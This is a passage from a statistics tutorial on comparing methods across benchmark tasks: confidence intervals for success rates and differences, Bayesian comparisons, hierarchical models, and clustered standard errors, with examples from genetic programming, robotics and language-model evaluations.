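*BOCoDe* (2026), a benchmark for methods that optimise engineering designs, reports several small groups of problems in which the Friedman test was significant but no pairwise comparison between methods was. The paper correctly calls this "a power limit rather than true parity".

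On large benchmarks, by contrast, even small differences can become statistically significant. *Beyond IID* (2026) compared 11 models for tabular data on 142 data sets. It reports significant differences both in the overall ranking and between pairs of models, using non-parametric tests, which don't assume normally distributed results.

Those results apply to a mix of data sets that the researchers selected by hand from 1,128 candidates. Models pretrained on many other tables trail the best traditional methods on several kinds of data in the full benchmark, but they close much of that gap on the 120 data sets with at most 100,000 training rows. A benchmark with fewer large data sets could therefore have produced a different ranking, with p-values just as small.

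### Tasks that are not independent

For the population question, these tests assume that the tasks are independent. Near-duplicate tasks make the evidence look stronger than it is. If we entered every task in the 2018 table twice, the Wilcoxon p-value for size-neutral UMAD against HAHD would fall from 0.08 to 0.015 with no new data.

Benchmarks rarely contain exact copies of a task, but many tasks share a source or a template. *TabOmics* (2026), which tests models on biological data, warns that its tasks are not independent and that Holm's correction does not fix this. It therefore treats its p-values as summaries of how consistent the results are, and reports them with the number of wins and the median difference. Rykhtik repeated part of his analysis with similar database and command-line tasks grouped together. The direction of every difference stayed the same, but he notes that grouping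 can't remove all the dependence.

Repeated measurements within one task are an even weaker substitute for new tasks. *Beyond IID* splits some of its smallest data sets into training and test parts up to 60 times, and in one analysis it applies a Wilcoxon test to these splits to decide whether a model is significantly better on a single data set. The splits reuse the same rows, so their results tend to be correlated, and the test will probably label too many differences significant. The comparison across all 142 data sets avoids this problem if each data set contributes one average per method.

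## Intervals and models that use every run

In the 2015 table, lexicase selection succeeded in 45 of 100 runs on Median and fitness sharing succeeded in 43, while neither method had any successes on Super Anagrams. The difference is not significant on either task. On Super Anagrams, we can be fairly sure that both methods almost always fail, but on Median, either method could still be ten percentage points better than the other. To tell these cases apart, we need to estimate the size of the difference and its uncertainty.

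### An interval for one success rate

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure designed to capture the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. The share it actually captures is its coverage. For a success rate, the textbook interval is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of runs. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results are roughly normally distributed.

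This interval fails when successes or failures are rare. With no successes in 100 runs, it runs from 0% to 0%, as if we had proved that the method can never succeed. Edwin Wilson proposed a better one in 1927, which contains every true rate that a z-test would not reject. For x successes in n runs, with z = 1.96, it is

(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z/(n + z²) × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)

The Wilson interval is centred on the success rate we would get by adding about two successes and two failures to the data. With no successes in 100 runs, the interval is 0% to 3.7%. For lexicase selection's four successes on Grade, it is 1.6% to 9.8%, while the textbook interval is 0.2% to 7.8%. For a method that succeeds in all of five runs, the Wilson interval is 57% to 100%.

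### An interval for a difference

Two methods' success rates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, so checking for overlap is too strict a test. On Mirror Image in the 2015 table, the difference between lexicase selection and fitness sharing is significant, although their Wilson intervals (69% to 85% and 54% to 73%) overlap.

Robert Newcombe's 1998 method combines two Wilson intervals into one for the difference. If the observed rates are p1 and p2, with Wilson limits l1, u1, l2 and u2, the new limits are

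lower: p1 − p2 − √((p1 − l1)² + (u2 − p2)²)

upper: p1 − p2 + √((u1 − p1)² + (p2 − l2)²)

Suppose we decide in advance that a difference of less than five points doesn't matter. Four pairs from the two tables then lead to four different conclusions:

| Task and methods | Successes | Difference, with 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syllables: shrinking UMAD and high-rate replacement | 48, 28 | 20 points (6.5 to 32.5) | Shrinking UMAD is better by more than five points |
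| Mirror Image, 2015: lexicase and fitness sharing | 78, 64 | 14 points (1.4 to 26.0) | Lexicase is better, but perhaps only slightly |
| Median: lexicase and fitness sharing | 45, 43 | 2 points (−11.6 to 15.5) | Too little data |
| Super Anagrams, 2015: lexicase and fitness sharing | 0, 0 | 0 points (−3.7 to 3.7) | Equal within five points |

The last pair is the only one for which the data establish practical equality, even though its chi-squared statistic is undefined. The 95% interval is a stricter standard than the usual equivalence test at the 5% level, which needs only the 90% interval to lie within the margin. With success rates near 45%, two methods with identical success counts would still need about 760 runs each before the 95% interval for their difference lay within five points of zero.

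Intervals also need a correction when a study makes many comparisons. Šidák's method widens each one to a 99.66% interval, so that all 15 intervals on a task are correct together in at least about 95% of experiments. For the first pair in the table, this interval runs from just below zero to 38 points.

### When there are only a few dozen tasks

Many language-model benchmarks have only a few dozen tasks and one result per task. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argued against using textbook intervals for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, simulated 200 data sets at each of four sizes from 3 to 100 items. Even with 100 items, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

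Bootstrap intervals also did badly. A bootstrap draws new samples from the observed results, with replacement, and measures how much the average varies among them. If a model solves all 20 items, every new sample also has a 100% success rate, so the interval has no width. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for a single success rate, and Bayesian intervals for comparing models.

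Their experiments somewhat favour the Bayesian methods because the true rates usually came from the same distribution that those methods assume, which guarantees that a Bayesian interval has the right coverage on average. When they tried other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally still covered at least as well as the textbook ones. But an interval with good average coverage can do badly at particular success rates.

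Arawjo looked for such cases when choosing default methods for evalstats, a Python package for analysing AI evaluations. Arawjo ran simulations with 15 to 100 items. For pass-or-fail scores, these included 12 success rates from 2% to 98%, and pairs of models in which the same model passed almost every item where their results differed. Arawjo also drew small samples from large real benchmarks and treated each full benchmark's average as the true value.

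On the synthetic data, the Wilson interval for a single success rate covered the true rate 95.3% of the time on average and 90.8% in the worst case, compared with 82.6% and 16.6% for the textbook interval. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. When two models attempted the same synthetic pass-or-fail items, the ordinary bootstrap covered the true difference only 63% of the time with 15 items and 89% with 100. On the real benchmarks, it reached 83% with 15 items and 95.5% with 100, which means that much of the failure comes from the deliberately extreme cases in the synthetic data.

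For such paired results, Arawjo recommends an interval that Douglas Bonett and Robert Price published in 2012. If b tasks favour the first model and c favour the second, out of n, it adds one imaginary task to each of these two counts. With q1 = (b + 1)/(n + 2) and q2 = (c + 1)/(n + 2), the interval is

q1 − q2 ± 1.96√((q1 + q2 − (q1 − q2)²)/(n + 2))

In the earlier example with 100 tasks, 12 favoured the new version of an agent and 4 favoured the old one. The interval for the difference in success rates is −0.2 to 15.9 points, which includes zero, but the mid-p version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.049, so the two disagree slightly. Arawjo recommends this test for pass-or-fail scores partly because the Wilcoxon test disagreed with the interval about three times as often as this test did.

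This is where the two papers part ways. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval for paired results, because every non-Bayesian method they tried had poor coverage on small samples. Arawjo tested their method against the Bonett–Price interval and preferred the latter. The results on synthetic data were:

| | Bonett–Price | Bayesian paired interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average coverage | 97.9% | 97.4% |
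| Worst coverage in any setting | 91.7% | 89.0% |
| False-positive rate | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Power | 20.4% | 24.4% |

The disagreement looks minor in these numbers. Each setting had only 300 repetitions, so chance alone could easily move its coverage by two or three points. The Bonett–Price interval also has slightly less power. The two papers differ more on larger samples. Bowyer and colleagues write that their recommended methods do no worse than the textbook ones when there is plenty of data, but Arawjo found that the paired Bayesian method gets worse beyond about 125 items. This is probably because the method relies on 10,000 random combinations of success rates and correlation, few of which fit a large data set well. The Bonett–Price interval is the simpler choice at any size.

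Arawjo also compared 11 ways of handling p-values from many pairs of models. With 30 or more items, the Romano–Wolf method did best. It works step by step, as Holm's does, but sets its thresholds by resampling the items to estimate how strongly the comparisons depend on each other. It can give too many false positives when almost all results are the same. Arawjo therefore recommends Shaffer's method with fewer than 30 items, or if any model has fewer than five successes or fewer than five failures. For simultaneous intervals, Šidák's correction did best.

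These recommendations apply to data with one score per item. Arawjo left validating methods for repeated runs to later work, so the simulations don't show which correction is best for a table like those in the 2015 and 2018 studies.

### The probability that one method is better

Bayesian analysis produces probabilities about the methods themselves, such as the probability that two methods are equal, which many readers mistake a p-value for. It needs a prior, a distribution that describes which success rates were plausible before the runs.

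*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two robot policies for flipping and serving a pancake. Policy A succeeded in 15 of 18 runs and policy B in 11 of 17. The example uses a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After s successes and f failures, the updated distribution for the true rate is a Beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and f + 1. This gives Beta(16, 4) for A, with an average of 80%, and Beta(12, 7) for B, with an average of 63%.

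To compare the policies, a computer draws thousands of pairs of rates, one from each distribution, and counts how often B's rate is higher. This happens in about 11% of draws, so the probability that B is the better policy is about 0.11. The same draws give a 95% credible interval, a range that contains the true difference with 95% probability if we accept the prior. It runs from roughly 10 percentage points in B's favour to 44 in A's.

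Kress-Gazit and colleagues also varied the number of runs while keeping the success rates about the same. If A succeeded in 5 of 6 runs and B in 6 of 9, the probability that B is better would be 0.28. With 150 of 180 for A and 110 of 170 for B, it would be below 0.0001.

The prior matters with so few runs. Fisher's exact test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.19 for the pancake results. The Bayesian calculation would give the same number if we replaced the uniform priors with priors that lean as far as possible against A and towards B. Patricia Altham proved this connection in 1969, and Bowyer and colleagues use it to explain why Fisher's test is so cautious.

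A Bayesian calculation for each pair doesn't solve the problem of multiple comparisons. If two methods are equally good, the calculated probability that the first is better will still be above 95% in about one experiment in 20, and below 5% equally often. A researcher who checks 15 pairs this way and reports the most extreme result will often be wrong. The uniform prior also gives substantial weight to differences as large as 60 points, even if the methods never differ by more than ten points on other tasks. We could use the results on those tasks to estimate which differences are plausible.

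### One model for every run

A model of the whole table can use that information. Its usual form is

logit(true success rate) = overall level + method effect + task effect + method-by-task effect

The logit of a rate p is log(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of success. It is 0 for a rate of 50% and can take any positive or negative value, so the model never predicts a rate below 0% or above 100%. Adding 0.8 to the logit raises a success rate of 50% to 69%, but raises a rate of 95% only to 97.7%.

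The task effect describes how easy a task is for all the methods, and the method effect describes how good a method is on average. With only these two terms, the gap between two methods on the logit scale would be the same for every task. The method-by-task effect allows for exceptions, such as PushGP's 56 successes on Twitter against 11 or fewer for GPT-4o.

McGinness, Pagendam and Offner (2026), in *Beyond State-of-the-Art*, fitted a model without this last term. They had eight language models answer yes-or-no questions about 200 machine-learning papers, and their statistical model had effects for the language model, the question and the paper. They used Dunnett's test to compare Gemini 3.1 Pro with each of the other seven language models. Four showed no significant difference from it, and the researchers chose one of these, the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, to review all 5,285 papers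 from a conference.

But they modelled whether the answer was yes, not whether it was correct. Two models could say yes equally often about completely different papers. Without a term for the interaction between language model and question, a model that says yes too often to one question and too rarely to another would also look normal. The lack of a significant difference is not strong evidence that the models are equal, either. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had a 50% chance of saying yes, the uncorrected 95% interval for Flash Lite would be about 48% to 59%. Their separate finding that the five strongest models gave the same answers more than 90% of the time supports the choice better.

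### Partial pooling

With 25 tasks and six methods, there are 150 method-by-task effects. We could estimate each one from only its own 100 runs, as separate tests do, or assume that they are all zero. A hierarchical model, also called a mixed model, uses partial pooling, a compromise between these two options. It treats the effects as draws from a shared distribution and estimates the spread of that distribution from the whole table. It then pulls each estimate towards the average, moving the noisiest estimates most.

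We can illustrate it with percentage points instead of logits. Size-neutral UMAD beat HAHD by an average of 2.3 points over the 25 tasks. Suppose the true differences average two points and vary between tasks with a standard deviation of five. If an observed difference has standard error e, the pooled estimate keeps a share 25/(25 + e²) of its distance from the average:

| Task | Successes (size-neutral UMAD, HAHD) | Observed difference | Standard error | Pooled estimate |
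|---|---|---|---|---|
| String Lengths Backwards | 94, 82 | +12 | 4.5 | +7.5 |
| Vector Average | 88, 77 | +11 | 5.3 | +6.2 |
| Replace Space with Newline | 87, 83 | +4 | 5.0 | +3.0 |
| X-Word Lines | 61, 63 | −2 | 6.9 | +0.6 |
| Syllables | 38, 51 | −13 | 7.0 | −3.1 |

HAHD's lead of 13 successes on Syllables shrinks to about three points, because a gap that large would be unusual for these two methods and could easily arise by chance in 100 runs. With 1,000 runs per method and the same success rates, the pooled estimate would be −10.6 points, because the Syllables data would then outweigh the information from other tasks.

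Partial pooling changes the multiple-comparison problem because it moves the estimates as well as changing the width of their intervals. A hierarchical model pulls extreme estimates, which are the most likely to be exaggerated, toward the others, whereas Bonferroni's correction only widens the interval around each estimate.

The model requires a larger observed gap when large true differences between the methods are rare. Suppose the average difference is zero and the standard error on each task is seven points. A single uncorrected test then needs an observed gap of about 14 points, and Bonferroni's correction for 15 tests raises that to 21. If the true differences have a standard deviation of five points, the pooled 95% interval excludes zero only for gaps above 24 points. If their standard deviation is 20 points, a gap of 15 is enough, which is close to the uncorrected threshold.

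This is the main argument behind Gelman, Hill and Yajima's claim that researchers using such models usually need no separate correction. The argument is good when the goal is to estimate differences, but the model does not guarantee a family-wise error rate at or below 5%. If a decision depends on that guarantee, Holm's method is still the safer choice.

### What the model predicts for new tasks

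The spread of the method-by-task effects also matters for the population question. In the illustration, true differences average two points with a standard deviation of five, so size-neutral UMAD would be the better method on about 66% of new tasks. More runs on the existing tasks would make the estimates of the mean and standard deviation more precise, but would not push the predicted share towards 100%. The prediction assumes that the new tasks resemble the existing ones.

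The spread also affects how to divide a fixed number of runs between tasks. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, split the variance of an average score over n tasks with T runs each into

(variance between tasks)/n + (variance between runs of one task)/(nT)

When the total number of runs, nT, is fixed, the second term is constant, so adding tasks always helps more than adding runs per task. In their example, the variance between tasks is five times the variance between runs. With 400 runs in total, four runs on each of 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 40 runs on each of ten tasks.

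The gain is smaller when we compare two methods on the same tasks, because task difficulty largely cancels out and only the method-by-task variation remains. Suppose size-neutral UMAD and HAHD each have 2,500 runs, with the same spread as before and a standard error of seven points per 100 runs. The standard error of their average difference would be 2.6 points with five tasks, 1.7 with 25 and 1.4 with 250. Going from five tasks to 25 is well worth the effort, but adding another 225 may not be if each takes days to write.

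### Too few tasks and too many perfect scores

A hierarchical model estimates the spread of the effects from the available tasks. If noise from the runs is negligible, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation extends from 0.8 to 1.4 times the observed one with 25 tasks, and from 0.6 to 2.9 times with five. With so few tasks, the prior for the spread strongly influences the results. Changing the standard deviation in the illustration from five points to 15 would make the estimate for Syllables −10.3. Changing it to two would make the estimate +0.9, which favours the other method. When they have only a handful of tasks, researchers should report results under several priors or avoid the model.

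Another problem is separation, which happens when a method succeeds in all of its runs on a task or in none. The logit of 100% is infinite, so the fit keeps improving as the estimate for that task becomes more extreme. Software may then stop with an error or report a very large effect with a very large standard error.

Lamberti (2026) encountered this problem in *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost*, which reports an experiment on how to give programming feedback to language models. Seven models edited 36 programs, receiving the requested changes either as a plain list or as comments that quoted the relevant lines of code. Each model had 13 runs per program with each format. In 81.9% of the combinations of model, program and format, either every run was correct or none was.

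Lamberti therefore dropped the logistic model and fitted a linear one, which treats the probability of success as a sum of effects. The feedback format could have a different effect on each program, so the model included the equivalent of a method-by-task term. But a linear model's assumptions about errors can't hold for outcomes that are only 0 or 1, so Lamberti used it only as a check. The main conclusions rest on a permutation test that uses one number per program, the difference between the two formats' success rates. If the format makes no difference, each program's number is equally likely to be positive or negative. The p-value is the share of all possible combinations of signs for which the average difference is at least as far from zero as the observed average.

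The hierarchical models for correctness and output length agreed with the permutation test in 80 of 89 comparisons. Six of the nine disagreements were about how often Llama 3.1, a weak model, made the changes correctly. It never succeeded with one version of the feedback and succeeded in 8.5% of runs with the other, and all the gains came from 9 of the 18 programs. Nine differences in the same direction give a permutation p-value of 2/2⁹, or 0.004. The difference was not significant in the hierarchical model, which also accounted for how much the gains varied between programs. Lamberti sensibly concluded that the evidence for those effects was not strong.

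An alternative to abandoning the logistic model was to add a prior that treats extremely large logits as implausible, which keeps every estimate finite. The results may then depend on the prior, but much less if we report them in percentage points. On Grade in the 2015 table, lexicase selection had four successes and tournament selection had none. With a uniform prior for each rate, the estimated odds of success are 5.2 times as high for lexicase selection. With the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, they are 9.4 times as high. The estimated difference in success rates is 3.9 percentage points with the uniform prior and 4.0 with the Jeffreys prior.

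### Standard errors that account for tasks

Researchers who only want an average score and its margin of error can account for differences between tasks without fitting a model. But the standard error depends on whether they are asking about the benchmark's own tasks or the wider population of tasks.

Mustahsan and colleagues ran GPT-5 with web search 64 times on each of the 26 hardest questions in GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, and it succeeded in 44.2% of the 1,664 runs. They also reported an intraclass correlation of 0.63, which means that differences between questions accounted for 63% of the variance in the results. From these figures we can calculate three standard errors:

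| What we assume | Standard error |
|---|---|
| These 26 questions are the only ones of interest | 0.7 points |
| All 1,664 runs are independent | 1.2 points |
| The 26 questions are a sample from a larger population | 7.8 points |

Mustahsan and colleagues recommend a confidence interval formula that treats all runs as independent. It gives the middle figure, which is too large for the benchmark question and far too small for the population question.

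For the population question, Evan Miller's 2024 paper *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends clustered standard errors. A cluster is a group of results that tend to succeed or fail together, such as several questions about one passage of text or repeated runs of one task. For N results, the squared standard error is

(ordinary standard error)² + (1/N²) × Σ (yi − ȳ)(yj − ȳ)

Here y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ȳ is the overall success rate, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different results in the same cluster. When results in the same cluster tend to agree, the sum is positive and the standard error grows. Suppose a method is run ten times on each of ten tasks, and it always solves six of the tasks and never solves the other four. The ordinary standard error is 4.9 percentage points and the clustered one is 15.5, the same as with a single run per task.

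Clustering can matter a lot even in a carefully controlled experiment. In Lamberti's study of how feedback format affected the length of one model's answers, 468 pairs of runs contained about as much information as 45 independent pairs. In a shirt-folding experiment by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, two robot policies each made five attempts from each of five starting positions. Both always succeeded from three positions and mostly failed from a fourth, so each policy's 25 attempts reveal much less about new positions than attempts from 25 different positions would.

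The clustered formula is itself a large-sample approximation. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, its intervals contained the true success rate too rarely when there was little data. Of the methods they tested, only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster had the right coverage at every sample size.

Bootstraps require the same choice between the two questions. In 2021, Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues released rliable, a software library that popularized bootstrap intervals in reinforcement learning, where papers often report only a few runs per task. By default, it resamples the runs within each task and keeps the set of tasks fixed, so its intervals suit the benchmark question. Lamberti instead resampled whole programs, keeping each program's runs together, which suits the population question.

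In the example with ten tasks, resampling runs within tasks would give a success rate of 60% every time, because no task has mixed results. Resampling the tasks would give a 95% interval of 30% to 90%. But like any bootstrap on a small sample, resampling ten tasks can give an interval that is too narrow. If the method had solved all ten tasks on every run, both intervals would be 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval for ten successes in ten tasks is 72% to 100%.
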